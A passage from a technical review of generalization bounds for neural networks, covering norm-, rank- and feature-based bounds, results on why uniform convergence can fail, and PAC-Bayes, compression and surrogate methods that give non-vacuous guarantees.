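Even the highest score in the table, 0.292, is modest, corresponding to about 65% of pairs in the right order. Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to choose one network from a set, and calculated how far its gap on the altered images was from the smallest in the set. On a scale from 0 for the best network to 1 for the worst, sharpness scored 0.144 and a random choice scored 0.394. Choosing the network with the highest accuracy on clean validation images scored 0.178, and its uncertainty range overlaps widely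 with that of sharpness.

### What a fair test would require

A measure can predict error well without explaining it. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a held-out test set predicts the error very accurately but does not reveal its cause. The VC dimension, by contrast, depends on too little to account for the differences between trained networks. A useful explanation has to predict those differences from a few properties of the network and the data, and its proponents should state in advance which changes it is meant to cover.

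A fair test would train networks to the same loss, change one setting at a time, use several seeds and filter out differences that are only noise. It would report the failures for each setting as well as the average. It would also calculate the quantity in the theorem, including the margin, the normalisation layers and the true linear maps of convolutions. Most of the negative results for spectral norms come from tests that fail at least one of these requirements.

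Zhang and Louis propose that researchers also check how the measure responds to the learning rate and optimiser, whether it ranks datasets by difficulty and rises with label noise, and whether it settles once the network has fitted its training data. All three checks are necessary, because insensitivity that helps a measure pass one can make it fail another. The number of weights, for example, does not change with the optimiser, but it is also the same for true and random labels. One PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to training settings than the path norm, but it had nearly the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10.

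The strongest test is to change the weights without changing the function. If a measure changes when every prediction stays the same, at least part of it has nothing to do with generalisation. With zero reference matrices, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues passes this test when layers are rescaled, but not in general. For example, adding a unit with large incoming weights and zero outgoing weights changes no output, but it can make the layer's spectral norm, and therefore the bound, arbitrarily large.

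## Bounds that use the whole spectrum or the learned features

The spectral norm of a layer reflects a single direction, whether or not the layer's inputs have any component along it. Two recent bounds account for many directions. Ledent and colleagues use all the singular values of each weight matrix, while Li and Xu use the spectrum of each layer's *features*, the activations it produces on the training data. Both bounds replace most of the dependence on norms with something close to a count of directions.

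### A soft count of singular values

For any p between 0 and 2, one can add up the p-th powers of a matrix's singular values:

‖W‖_p^p = σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …

The p-th root of this sum is the *Schatten p quasi-norm*. (It is only a "quasi"-norm because it violates the triangle inequality when p is below 1.) At p = 2 it is the Frobenius norm. As p approaches 0, every nonzero singular value contributes 1 to the sum, which becomes the rank. Dividing each singular value by the largest one first gives a *soft rank*:

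r_p(W) = (σ₁/σ_max)^p + (σ₂/σ_max)^p + …

A 100 × 100 layer, which we call the decaying layer, has one singular value of 1 and 99 of 0.1. Its soft rank is 100 at p = 0, 32 at p = 0.5, 10.9 at p = 1 and 1.99 at p = 2.

The earlier result about weight decay in linear networks is one reason to expect trained networks to have low soft ranks. With L layers, the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a given overall map is L times the sum of the map's singular values raised to the power 2/L. Suppose the map has only one nonzero singular value, equal to 1, and we add a second of 0.01. This raises the minimum sum of squares by 1% with two layers, 40% with ten and 83% with 50. In a deep linear network, weight decay therefore comes close to penalising the rank itself.

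ReLU networks are harder to analyse. Ledent and colleagues cite results showing that, under specific conditions, the rank of each layer's activations converges to a *bottleneck rank*, the smallest number of dimensions that can represent the data. Their own bound instead requires the weight matrices to have low rank, and they acknowledge this mismatch as a limitation.

### Splitting each matrix at a threshold

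The key step in the proof covers the set of possible weight matrices W of one layer. Suppose the layer has n inputs and n units, its input vectors have length at most 1, and the cover must approximate its outputs to within ε. Let S be the largest allowed value of ‖W‖_p^p.

1. Choose a threshold τ and split W into two matrices, one with the singular values above τ and one with the rest.
2. Each singular value above τ adds more than τ^p to the sum, so there are at most S/τ^p of them. A matrix of rank k has about 2nk free numbers, so the logarithm of the covering number for this part is about 2n·S/τ^p.
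3. The remainder has at most n singular values, none above τ, so its squared Frobenius norm is at most nτ². A norm-based cover of this part has a logarithm of about nτ²/ε².

These estimates leave out logarithmic factors. A higher threshold makes the low-rank part cheaper to cover and the remainder more expensive. Balancing the two gives

ln(covering number of one layer) ≲ 2n · S^(2/(p+2)) / ε^(2p/(p+2))

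For the decaying layer, a threshold just above 0.1 splits the matrix into a rank-one part with about 200 free numbers and a remainder with squared Frobenius norm 0.99. At ε = 0.1, the remainder contributes about 100, for a total of 300. Treating the layer as an ordinary matrix of rank 100 would give 20,000. At ε = 0.01 the total rises to about 10,000, and at ε = 0.001 the remainder alone contributes almost a million, so counting every direction gives a smaller total.

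The saving therefore depends on how precise the cover has to be. Later layers can magnify an error in an early layer, so the early layers need a precise cover (a small ε) if the later spectral norms are large.

### What the exponent changes

For a ReLU network whose layers all have width n, with zero reference matrices and the same p in every layer, the main term of the theorem is

√( (L/m) · Q^(2p/(p+2)) · (2n)^((2p+2)/(p+2)) · [ r_p(W₁)^(2/(p+2)) + … + r_p(W_L)^(2/(p+2)) ] )

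where Q = 2L·B·P/γ contains the depth, the input length, the product of spectral norms and the margin. The theorem holds for all values of p at once, and each layer can have its own, so one can choose them after training.

At p = 0, Q disappears and the bound counts parameters. At p = 2, the whole term grows as √Q, which is still milder than the direct proportionality to B·P/γ in the older norm-based bounds. For the decaying layer, the contribution inside the square root, before the factor L/m, is as follows:

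| p | Soft rank | Power of Q | Contribution if Q = 1 | Contribution if Q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.4 | 9,300 | 23,000 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 0.67 | 5,800 | 27,000 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 1 | 4,000 | 40,000 |

In a network without biases, no margin exceeds √2·B·P, so Q is at least √2·L for any γ that some training example reaches. With five layers this minimum is about 7, which is also roughly the value of Q at which p = 0 becomes the best choice. Constants aside, the decay of this layer's singular values barely improves the theorem's bound. A steeper decay helps more. If the 99 small singular values are 0.001, p = 0.5 gives about 4,500 at Q = 10.

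With p = 0 in every layer, the number of examples needed is of the order of

width × rank × depth² = n·r·L²

For five layers of width 1,000 and rank 100, this is 2.5 million. Counting all the weights in the same way gives n²L², or 25 million, and the norm-based bounds give 12.5 million when all nonzero singular values are 1. The product of spectral norms now appears inside a logarithm, which grows in proportion to depth and so contributes one of the two factors of L.

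An earlier low-rank bound by Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio contains a factor C^L, where L is the number of layers. Ledent and colleagues estimate that C is at least 11, which makes the factor at least about 160,000 for five layers. Their own theorem has no exponential factor, but its constants are also large. In the explicit version, the main term contains the factor 960·ln(m), which is about 10,000 for m = 50,000 examples, multiplied by another logarithm.

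### Growth with width on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Ledent and colleagues designed MNIST networks to have low rank. The trained weights were close enough to exactly low-rank that the bound with p = 0 was already tighter than one that counts all the weights, and the improvement grew with width.

The CIFAR-10 networks had three convolutional layers followed by five fully connected ones, whose width ranged from 100 to 1,000. When the researchers optimised p after training the widest network, p tended to be 0 for the convolutional layers and larger for the fully connected ones. Convolutional layers already use few parameters, and their spectral norms are larger because each filter acts at many positions.

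To isolate the effect of width, they also fixed p at several values and divided each bound by its value at width 100. For moderate p, the bound grew linearly up to a width of about 300, stayed roughly constant up to 700, and grew again, less steadily, from 800 to 1,000. A pure parameter-counting bound grew linearly throughout. The plateau is closer to the behaviour of the test error, which was 27.9% at width 100. It suggests that the wider networks did not use all their capacity, although the researchers trained only one network at each width.

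### From weights to features

A layer's weights affect its output only along the directions that its inputs span. Let F be the *feature matrix* of layer l, whose columns are the layer's inputs, one for each training example. Changing the weights from W to W′ changes the layer's output on the training data by (W′ − W)F, which is zero if the change affects only directions orthogonal to every column of F. A bound therefore need not depend on the weights along those directions, even if those weights are large.

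Li and Xu turn this observation into a bound of the following form, which they state informally:

gap ≲ √( (1/m) · Σ over layers of (d_l + d_(l−1)) · d_eff(features entering layer l) )

Here d_l is the number of units in layer l, and d_eff is an *effective dimension*, described below. The bound is similar in form to that of Ledent and colleagues at p = 0, but uses the effective dimension of the features instead of the rank of the weights.

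As in PAC-Bayes, the bound starts from a probability distribution over networks that is fixed before training. The complexity of a trained network is ln(1/π), where π is the probability of drawing a network whose outputs are within a distance ε of the trained network's. If one draw in a million is that close, the complexity is 13.8. The gap is at most a constant times ε + √(complexity/m), plus a small term for the confidence level. The guarantee applies to the trained network, not a noisy version of it, and each network has its own complexity.

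To estimate π, Li and Xu compare the trained network with another one by changing one layer at a time. For two linear layers this is the identity

W₂′W₁′ − W₂W₁ = W₂′(W₁′ − W₁) + (W₂′ − W₂)W₁

For L layers, the difference is a sum of L terms. In each term, only one layer's weights differ, and the features entering that layer are those of the trained network. The later layers magnify the change by at most a local Lipschitz constant M_l.

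The *effective rank* counts the feature directions that matter at precision ε. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of L·M_l²·FFᵀ. Apart from the factor L·M_l², each is the sum of the squared feature components along one direction, over all training examples. If R limits the size of the weights, then

effective rank = number of eigenvalues with λ_k·R² ≥ mε²/2

d_eff = ½ · Σ over those eigenvalues of ln( 8R²λ_k / (mε²) )

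The two widths enter the bound for different reasons. With r effective directions, each of the d_l units needs r weights, which gives d_l·r. Nobody knows before training which r directions will matter, so the bound must allow for every r-dimensional subspace of a d_(l−1)-dimensional space, which adds roughly d_(l−1)·r.

### Norms inside a logarithm

The claim of an exponential improvement is based on the norms entering the bound through the sensitivity M_l, which is inside a logarithm, whereas the older bounds multiply by the norms directly. Li and Xu show that applying ln x ≤ x turns their bound into one with a product of spectral norms. When x is a million, this step replaces about 13.8 with 1,000,000.

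Overestimating each of ten later layers by a factor of 5 makes a norm-based bound about ten million times larger. Here, the same overestimates add only about 16 to the term for each direction already counted.

The overestimate also brings more directions above the threshold. If the eigenvalues fall exponentially, the number of extra directions grows only logarithmically with the overestimate, and d_eff grows as the square of a logarithm. If they fall as 1/k², the same overestimate can multiply the number of directions by up to ten million, so in practice the bound would count every direction the layer has. The improvement is therefore exponential only for features with rapidly falling spectra. The bound also still depends on depth, since the logarithm of a product of L norms can grow in proportion to L.

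### Directions that appear only in new data

Li and Xu prove one theorem without a condition on the feature directions, but it cannot be computed from the training sample because it adds m times the corresponding average over all possible inputs to FFᵀ. This added term covers features that only new images activate.

A second theorem uses only the training features, but it requires a *subspace condition*. Along the directions that the training features use, the average energy on new data must be at most a constant times that on the training data. Along all other directions, it must be below the level that the bound already ignores at precision ε. Li and Xu leave open whether this condition follows from simpler regularity properties of the features. They suggest sample splitting, which would measure the features on separate data, as an alternative.

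The condition is very strong because it must hold for every network within the norm limit and at every precision. It fails if a first-layer unit is inactive on all the training images but active on some new ones. The unit's feature is zero on the training data, so at a fine enough precision its energy on new data exceeds the permitted level. Such a unit exists whenever new inputs have a positive chance of lying outside the cone of non-negative combinations of the training inputs, which is likely for real images because they contain noise. The condition would be more plausible if it only had to hold for trained networks at the precision actually used.

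### The measured dimension

Li and Xu call the sum in their bound, with its small logarithmic terms, the *Riemannian Dimension*. They computed it from the training features of their MNIST networks, with the product of spectral norms in place of the local Lipschitz constants. The fourth column below takes the counting bound for 32-bit weights from the first section, without its confidence term:

| Width | Riemannian Dimension | √(dimension/m) | Counting 32-bit weights | Measured gap |
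|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.4 × 10^7 | 32.7 | 33.2 | 0.0205 |
| 256 | 5.6 × 10^7 | 30.5 | 35.3 | 0.0191 |
| 1,024 | 5.3 × 10^7 | 29.6 | 51.2 | 0.0215 |
| 4,096 | 4.8 × 10^7 | 28.3 | 145.7 | 0.0210 |

A bound of about 30 on an error rate is vacuous. The theorem also adds ε and multiplies by an unspecified constant. Even ignoring both, the widest network would need 48 million training images, 800 times as many as MNIST has, to bring the term down to 1. For the narrowest network, the elementary counting argument gives an equally good bound without a subspace condition.

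The Riemannian Dimension fell by a quarter while the number of weights rose 19-fold, and Li and Xu take this as an explanation of why overparameterised networks generalise. The gaps measured on MNIST give little support for this explanation. Across all seven widths, the network with the smaller dimension had the smaller gap in 11 of 21 pairs, about as many as expected by chance.

The fall must come from smaller logarithms, because the count of directions rises from about 14.8 million for the narrowest network to 17.7 million for the widest. This count is each layer's effective rank multiplied by the two widths, summed over layers. The first three weight matrices account for more than 90% of both totals, because the features entering them have high effective ranks.

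The features of the later layers are strongly compressed. In the widest network, the effective rank was 59 out of 4,096 after the third hidden layer, and between 12 and 15 from the fifth onwards. The narrowest network also ended with an effective rank of about 13 to 15, out of 64. In both networks, the effective rank of the late layers was only a little higher than the number of classes.

On CIFAR-10, the dimension fell from 8.8 × 10^6 for a 20-layer ResNet to 2.6 × 10^6 for a 110-layer one, and the generalisation gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 percentage points. Across six depths, the network with the smaller dimension also had the smaller gap in 13 of 15 pairs. Dividing the dimension by the 50,000 training images and taking the square root still gives 7 to 14, so these bounds are vacuous as well.

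The ResNet ranks are also less reliable than those for MNIST. To save memory, Li and Xu compressed each feature matrix to at most an eighth of its dimension. For the 20-layer network, every rank they list equals that maximum (384 out of 3,072 at the input, for example), so the true ranks may be higher.

At the other extreme, the 110-layer network has an effective rank of 0 at the input. Taken literally, this means that setting all the first layer's weights to zero would have no effect that matters at the chosen precision. But the network classifies about 94% of test images correctly, so either the precision is too coarse or the calculation underestimates how sensitive the later layers are. One possible cause is that the calculation treats the ResNets as plain fully connected networks, which leaves out batch normalisation.

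### Equal or decaying singular values

The bounds in this family disagree about which spectrum is desirable. Compare the decaying layer with an equal layer, a 100 × 100 matrix whose singular values are all 1, and stack five layers of one kind:

| Quantity | Equal layers | Decaying layers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 1 | 1 |
| Squared ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm | 100 | 1.99 |
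| Rank | 100 | 100 |
| Soft rank at p = 1 | 100 | 10.9 |
| Product of the smallest singular values | 1 | 0.00001 |
| δ from the formula of Jia and colleagues | 0 | almost 2b |

At the same margin, the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues is about seven times smaller for the layers with decaying singular values than for the layers with equal ones. The bound of Ledent and colleagues is the same for both at p = 0, because both have full rank, and can be smaller for the decaying layers at larger p. If the small singular values were exactly zero, the quantity inside the square root at p = 0 would be 100 times smaller. The formula of Jia and colleagues gives the opposite ranking, since δ is 0, the best possible value, for the equal layers and nearly 2b for the decaying ones.

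Part of the disagreement comes from comparing the networks at the same margin. Suppose two training images of different classes are a distance of 1 apart and differ only along a direction that every decaying layer shrinks to a tenth. After five layers their outputs are 0.00001 apart, so at least one of the two margins is at most 0.000007. If γ is small enough that both images have a margin of at least γ, then B/γ is above 140,000 for inputs of length 1. Harmful contraction therefore raises the norm-based bounds by reducing the margin. These bounds are smaller for decaying layers only if the few directions that survive are enough to separate the classes.

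The isometry formula, by contrast, counts all contraction as harmful, including contraction between images of the same class. It also assumes that the data may vary along every direction with a nonzero singular value. This makes it jump. If the 99 small singular values fall from 0.1 to 0.001, δ stays near 2b. If they become exactly 0, the smallest nonzero singular value is 1 and δ drops to 0. In a linear network whose layers line up, going from 0.1 to 0 changes the output by at most 0.00001 of the input's length. (The simpler theorem of Jia and colleagues, which limits only expansion, gives δ′ = 0 for both kinds of layer.)

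The two preferences are compatible when the features entering a layer span few dimensions. If they span only 12, a matrix of rank at most 12 can replace the weight matrix without changing the outputs on those features. For the equal layer, the replacement has 12 singular values of 1 and 88 of 0, so its rank is 12 instead of 100, and it still preserves every distance between the features. The two preferences therefore conflict over directions in which the features have little or no component.

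Nong and Ledent obtain their count of nonzero weights by applying the threshold argument to individual weights instead of singular values. A layer with equal singular values is not necessarily complex. The 100 by 100 identity matrix, for example, has only 100 nonzero weights, although a bound based on rank treats it as a full matrix of 10,000. For a dense matrix of rank one, the bound based on rank gives the smaller count.

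### Spectra of trained networks

Training seems to produce decaying spectra in large fully connected layers. Ledent and colleagues limited only the spectral norms in their CIFAR-10 networks, and the singular values of a fully connected layer fell faster as the width grew. The researchers note that smaller networks and layers do not always have low rank. Their MNIST spectra are weaker evidence because the design favoured low rank from the start.

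The feature ranks that Li and Xu measured are also evidence against the idea that a good classifier preserves all distances. Their MNIST networks reached about 2% test error with late features that used about a dozen directions. After a short initial phase of training, both the effective ranks and the Riemannian Dimension fell sharply. All these networks were trained with both momentum gradient descent and weight decay, so the results don't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of weight decay.

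By contrast, Jia and colleagues lowered test error by keeping singular values near 1, although easier optimisation could explain the gain. Newhouse and colleagues later found no benefit from raising small singular values. None of these experiments compares the generalisation gaps of networks with equal and decaying singular values at the same training loss, so they show which spectra training produces but not which ones reduce the gap.

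A network can compress its features even when its weights have equal singular values, as the earlier network with an 80° rotation illustrates. A network trained with nearly orthogonal weights could compress its features through its ReLUs in the same way, and the compression would not be visible in its weight spectra.

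## Why some guarantees must fail, and how tighter ones are obtained

A more careful analysis can partly tighten a norm-based bound, for example by accounting for successive layers that stretch their inputs most in directions that do not line up. Two theorems show that some kinds of guarantee stay loose however careful the analysis is. Other guarantees for deep networks do limit the error to well below 100%, but they apply to a substitute for the trained network or rely on data not used to train it.

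### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that a guarantee can get larger with more training data, when it should get smaller. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, using gradient descent on one image at a time. Each run stopped when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10.

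The test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43. The distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to m. With γ set to 10, the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as m^0.68, although both contain a factor of 1/√m. At these rates, ten times as much data divides the test error by 2.7 and multiplies the bounds by 4.8, whereas a bound based on parameter counting falls as m grows.

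A different reference point for the weights would not help much, because two networks that started from the same weights but trained on independent samples also ended up further apart as m grew. A larger γ did not remove the growth either. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the effect depends on the training procedure, but Nagarajan and Kolter suspected a problem in uniform convergence itself.

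### A good classifier that uniform convergence cannot certify

Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first part encodes the label as x₁ = 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The second part is noise, made up of D independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance 32/D.

Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example, which gives

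w₁ = 2m·u and w₂ = y₁x₂⁽¹⁾ + … + y_m x₂⁽ᵐ⁾

where x₂⁽ⁱ⁾ is the noise in the i-th training example. The classifier is right about an input when y times its score is positive. The signal always contributes 4 to this product. What the noise contributes depends on whether the classifier has already seen it. For m = 1,000 and D = 1,024,000, the values are as follows, with standard deviations:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | y × score |
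|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | 36 ± 1 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | −28 ± 1 |

The classifier makes no training errors and mislabels only about 0.003% of new examples. But if we replace every x₂ in the training sample S with −x₂, the classifier mislabels every example in the resulting sample S′. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is as likely to occur as S.

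Uniform convergence cannot give a tight bound when such pairs exist. A guarantee with failure probability ν may exclude a fraction ν of all possible samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. Call the remaining samples G. Since S and S′ have the same distribution, each falls outside G with probability at most ν, so both lie in G with probability at least 1 − 2ν. Some S in G therefore has its S′ in G too, and gives a classifier that has a low expected error but is wrong on all of S′. The guarantee must hold for this classifier on S′, because both samples are in G. The classifier's expected error is at most ε and its observed error on S′ is 1, so the bound must be at least 1 − ε.

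Restricting the set of classifiers does not help, because the argument already uses the smallest set, the classifiers that gradient descent returns on samples in G. All of these can have an expected error of at most ε. The norm-based bound for a linear unit is an example of this failure. The weight vector has length 6√m and the inputs have length about 5.7, so with a margin of 36 the bound MB/(γ√m) is about 0.94 for every m, provided D grows in proportion to m.

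Nagarajan and Kolter also trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to separate two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The test error fell roughly as 1/√m as the number of training points, m, grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network mislabelled all the moved points, although they too form a typical sample. This part of the result is experimental, not proven, but the training procedure was ordinary.

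### What the example covers

The theorem covers *two-sided* guarantees, which limit the absolute value of the gap for every network in a set. These include the Rademacher and covering bounds. The theorem still applies when each network has its own bound based on its norms. PAC-Bayes bounds usually limit only one side, but Nagarajan and Kolter proved that they are also nearly vacuous in these examples.

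A one-sided guarantee, which limits only how far expected error can exceed training error, would avoid this failure. If every classifier in the set has an expected error of at most ε, then no classifier's expected error can exceed its training error by more than ε. The failure comes only from samples on which a good classifier has a high error, which is harmless in practice. But this one-sided guarantee assumes the low expected error that a bound is supposed to establish, and Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make the existing proof techniques one-sided.

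They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. The theorem does not rule out methods like *algorithmic stability*, which measures how much the trained network changes when one training example changes. They only conjecture that, for deep networks in general, gradient descent finds a function that is simple on a large scale but has tiny fluctuations around the training data.

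### Proving the bound for a surrogate

In the linear example, setting w₂ to zero gives a classifier with few weights, which uniform convergence can handle. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, build a general method on this idea. They compare the trained network with a *surrogate*, a similar but simpler predictor, and split the average gap into three parts:

gap of the network = (expected loss of network − expected loss of surrogate) + gap of the surrogate + (training loss of surrogate − training loss of network)

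Only the middle part needs uniform convergence.

One of their examples classifies strings of bits by whether at most half the bits are ones. The classifier mislabels the exact opposite of each training string (every bit flipped), unless that opposite is also in the training set, and labels all other strings correctly. Its expected error is tiny, but it is wrong on a whole sample of opposites, so uniform convergence fails as before. The surrogate discards the first k bits of each training string and averages the classifier's predictions over random replacements, which spreads each error over 2^k strings. With 1,000 strings of 100 bits and k = 20, their theorem limits the average gap to about 1.4 percentage points.

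A second example is linear regression with more features than observations, where the predictor fits noisy labels exactly. The surrogate is the predictor the same procedure would find if the labels had no noise. Under certain conditions on the inputs, uniform convergence works for these surrogates, and a separate argument bounds the effect of the noise.

Neither example contradicts Nagarajan and Kolter. The method still needs a separate argument that the network does about as well as its surrogate on new data. Negrea and colleagues also warn that the split can become circular. A surrogate that does not depend on the training data has no gap on average, so the entire gap moves into the third part. For deep networks trained on images, the hard step is finding a surrogate for which all three parts are small.

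### No bound is tight for every distribution

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, ask whether any formula could estimate a network's error accurately in all cases, using only the training set and the trained network. Suppose a class of networks can label d images in every possible way, and the training set contains at most d/2 of them. Two situations can then look identical:

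- The algorithm happens to favour the correct labelling and returns it whenever it fits the data. The error is 0.
- The algorithm picks any labelling that fits the data. It is wrong on about half of the unseen images, so its error is at least about 25%.

One cannot tell from the training set and the network which situation has occurred. Gastpar and colleagues proved that any estimate is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points about half the time in at least one of them. A bound that holds for every labelling must allow for the second situation, so it is loose in the first.

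Knowing the training algorithm does not remove the problem. If a class of functions is rich enough and an algorithm learns some of them well, no formula can accurately estimate the algorithm's error for all of them. In one example with 11 labels, the error of any such algorithm is either 0 or 91%, and estimates come within 45 percentage points of it with probability at most 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss between the two values.

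The theorem shows that a uniformly tight bound needs assumptions about the data or the algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues say that it does not show that a given bound is loose for a given network and dataset. They think the theorem covers spectral-norm bounds, among others, but acknowledge that this is open to debate. It does not cover bounds that use held-out data.

### Whether these results apply to the local isometry bound

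Nagarajan and Kolter's argument applies to the simpler theorem of Jia and colleagues, which uses only the limit on expansion. The first term of the theorem's bound covers every pair of inputs in a cell, and the second holds for any typical sample. In the linear example, the bound for the classifier trained on S therefore also holds on S′ with probability at least 1 − 2ν. The gap on S′ is at least 1 − ε, so the bound must also be at least 1 − ε.

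The example does not test the main theorem, which also limits contraction, because that theorem assumes the network keeps every direction in which inputs vary. A linear classifier with a single score keeps only one direction, while the noise varies in D directions.

Constrained training is a form of explicit regularisation, so the negative result does not automatically extend to it. But it would not help in the linear example, because the only singular value of a single weight vector is its length, and clipping that length after training leaves every predicted label unchanged, including the wrong ones on S′.

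The theorem of Gastpar and colleagues also covers the simpler bound, which assumes nothing about how labels depend on images. The theorem requires networks that can label twice as many images as the training set contains in every possible way. For CIFAR-10, that means 100,000 images, and by the formula of Zhang and colleagues, a two-layer network needs only 203,072 parameters to label that many images of the same dimensions in every possible way.

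However, the local isometry bound is vacuous for images mainly because of the number of cells, which would be enough to make it vacuous even if both theorems were false.

### Random weights, with the noise chosen to suit the bound

Dziugaite and Roy obtained their bound of 16.1% by using gradient descent to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. They optimised a separate mean and noise level for each weight, with a prior centred on the random initial weights. The guarantee applies to the resulting network with random noise in its weights, not to the one that ordinary training produced.

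Setting the noise level separately for each weight matters. A weight that stays at the centre of the prior but must have ten times less noise than the prior adds about 1.8 to the KL divergence. If all 471,000 weights of the digit network needed this precision, the divergence would be about 850,000 and the complexity term about 280%. The bound is informative only because most weights tolerate much more noise.

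Later work reduces the divergence by centring the prior on a network trained with part of the data, and computes the bound on the rest. Bazinet and colleagues used 20% of the MNIST training set for the first step and obtained a bound of 2.28% for a randomised network with a test error of 0.82%. On CIFAR-10 they used 60% or 70%, and the bound was 14.04% for a test error of 11.33%. The KL divergences were only 4.7 and 1.6, so the second step barely changed the networks. Most of the learning took place in the first step, which the bound does not penalise, so the remaining images served almost as a test set.

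### Networks that fit into a few bytes

Compression bounds again rely on counting networks. If a code fixed before training describes the network in C bits, the complexity term is roughly √(C·ln 2 / 2m). With m = 50,000 training images, C must be at most about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes, to keep this term below 10 percentage points.

Lotfi and colleagues (2022) came closer to this target by training a few numbers that determine all the weights through a fixed random map, then rounding and encoding them. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lotfi's bounds as 11.6% on MNIST, where the test error was about 1%, and about 58% on CIFAR-10. Bazinet and colleagues combined compression with pretraining on part of the data, so that only the later change to the network needed encoding. The encoded change took up 30 to 40 bytes. The bound was 2.45% on MNIST, where the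 test error was 0.89%, and 20.15% on CIFAR-10, where the test error was 14.95%. On CIFAR-10, the compressed change hardly improved on the pretrained network, if at all.

The same approach now works for a language model with four billion parameters. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied training in which an automatic check, such as a unit test, rewards correct answers. They trained a "teacher" with a large update to Qwen3.5-4B, then trained a "student" to imitate it with a tiny update. They then rounded each number in the student's update to one of five values.

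The guarantee is a lower limit on the student's accuracy on new prompts. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, it was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The training sets contained between 439,000 and 2.5 million prompts. For the 456,000 mathematics questions, a complexity penalty of 7 to 8 points corresponds to an update of at most about 8,400 bits, or roughly one kilobyte. A standard low-rank update to the same model gave only vacuous bounds.

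Zhu and colleagues certify only the student, which kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Their guarantee also requires the base model to be fixed before the prompts are drawn. This condition fails if the model's pretraining data included some of the same questions.

### Certifying the original network

Bazinet and colleagues extend these guarantees to the unmodified network. If a surrogate labels an image correctly and the network agrees with it, the network is right too. Therefore

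error of the network ≤ error of the surrogate + share of images on which they disagree

PAC-Bayes or compression limits the first term. The second term requires images held out from training, but no labels. For CIFAR-10, the held-out set contained 9,000 images. The target networks had test errors of 0.50% on MNIST and 5.84% on CIFAR-10. The bounds on these errors were 3.45% and 35.06% with compressed surrogates, and 4.83% and 28.13% with randomised surrogates. A norm-based bound for the same networks gave about 3 × 10^8 % and 4 × 10^21 %.

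The tightest results, 1.79% and 17.36%, came from a surrogate trained on a random subset of the labelled images, with the others as its test set. If the 9,000 held-out images have labels, however, one can test the original network on them directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error of 5.84% on these images would give a bound of about 7.4% at the same 99% confidence. The surrogate is therefore useful mainly when labels are expensive. The method can also compare two networks without certifying either. For two language models, it gave a bound of about 2% on the share of inputs where a version rounded to 4 bits disagreed with the original.

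Göring and colleagues replace the separate surrogate with a *nearest-neighbour* rule. The rule compares images by their features in the network's last hidden layer and gives each image the most common label among the most similar training images. They divide the training data into five parts and train five extra networks, each without one part. The bound for the original network is the sum of three quantities: the nearest-neighbour rule's error on the part left out, the rule's disagreement with the extra network, and the extra network's disagreement with the original on unlabelled images.

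For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, these were 5.7, 1.8 and 1.2 percentage points. Allowances for chance raised the total to 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, the bound was 44.6% and the test error was 19.4%. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the bound was 99.3%, although the test error was 37.1%.

The table shows the best of these results for each approach, with the measured errors in brackets. Göring and colleagues report their results at 95% confidence, and Bazinet and colleagues at 99%.

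| Method | What it certifies | Data needed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, pretrained | Network with random weights | Training set, split in two | 2.28% (0.82%) | 14.04% (11.33%) |
| Compression, pretrained | Compressed network | Training set, split in two | 2.45% (0.89%) | 20.15% (14.95%) |
| Surrogate from a random subset | Original network | Training set and unlabelled images | 1.79% (0.50%) | 17.36% (5.84%) |
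| Nearest neighbours | Original network | Training set and unlabelled images | 2.6% (0.6%) | 12.4% (4.3%) |

### What a tight guarantee explains

Several of these methods come close to testing on held-out data, which measures the error without explaining it. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) certify two frozen language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, with a bound based on the number of features from a fixed dictionary that the models' activations use. The bound becomes non-vacuous with about 50,000 held-out samples. They concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the held-out loss would give a smaller bound, but argue that it would give no insight into structure. Still, adding a complexity term to a bound that is valid without it cannot show that this complexity controls generalisation.

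Zhang and Louis split the compression bound of Lotfi and colleagues into the compressed network's training error and a complexity term. The training error was large, and it rose towards that network's test error as the training set grew. The complexity term stayed almost flat on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bound was tight mainly because the compressed network no longer fitted its training data well. Explaining that network's small gap between training and test error does not explain why the original network generalises despite fitting its data almost perfectly.

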